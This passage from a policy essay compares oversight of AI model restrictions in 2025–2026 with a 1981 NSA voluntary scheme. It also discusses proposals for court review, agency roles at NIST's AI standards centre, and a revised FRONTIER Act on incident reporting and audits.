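The NSA's voluntary scheme of 1981 was more independent than any measure discussed here from 2025 or 2026. Its designers could allow that independence because the author kept the final decision on publication. A binding restriction needs more protection than a voluntary one, but the two most forceful measures in the table, the letter and Anthropic's original limits, had very little.

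The companies and the government also respond to different pressures. Anthropic changed its policy in about a day because the people it had offended could complain publicly and switch to a competitor. People can't switch away from the Commerce Department, but a court can block its actions and Congress can change its powers. Both kinds of pressure fell short in 2026. Anthropic's users got an explanation but no way to appeal, and Legion's lawsuit ended before a judge could rule.

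Several proposals would put the missing steps into law. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with compulsory disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that Congress define each agency's job and have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian body within NIST, lead evaluation. That would separate evaluating models from the NSA's work of breaking foreign codes, for which a model that hacks well is also useful.

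Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November and have promised to investigate AI companies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised FRONTIER Act, a bill that would expand safety incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. The audits might show an inspector how a laboratory trains its models. As their supporters describe them, none of these proposals would let a university contest a company's decision to keep a cheap training method secret.
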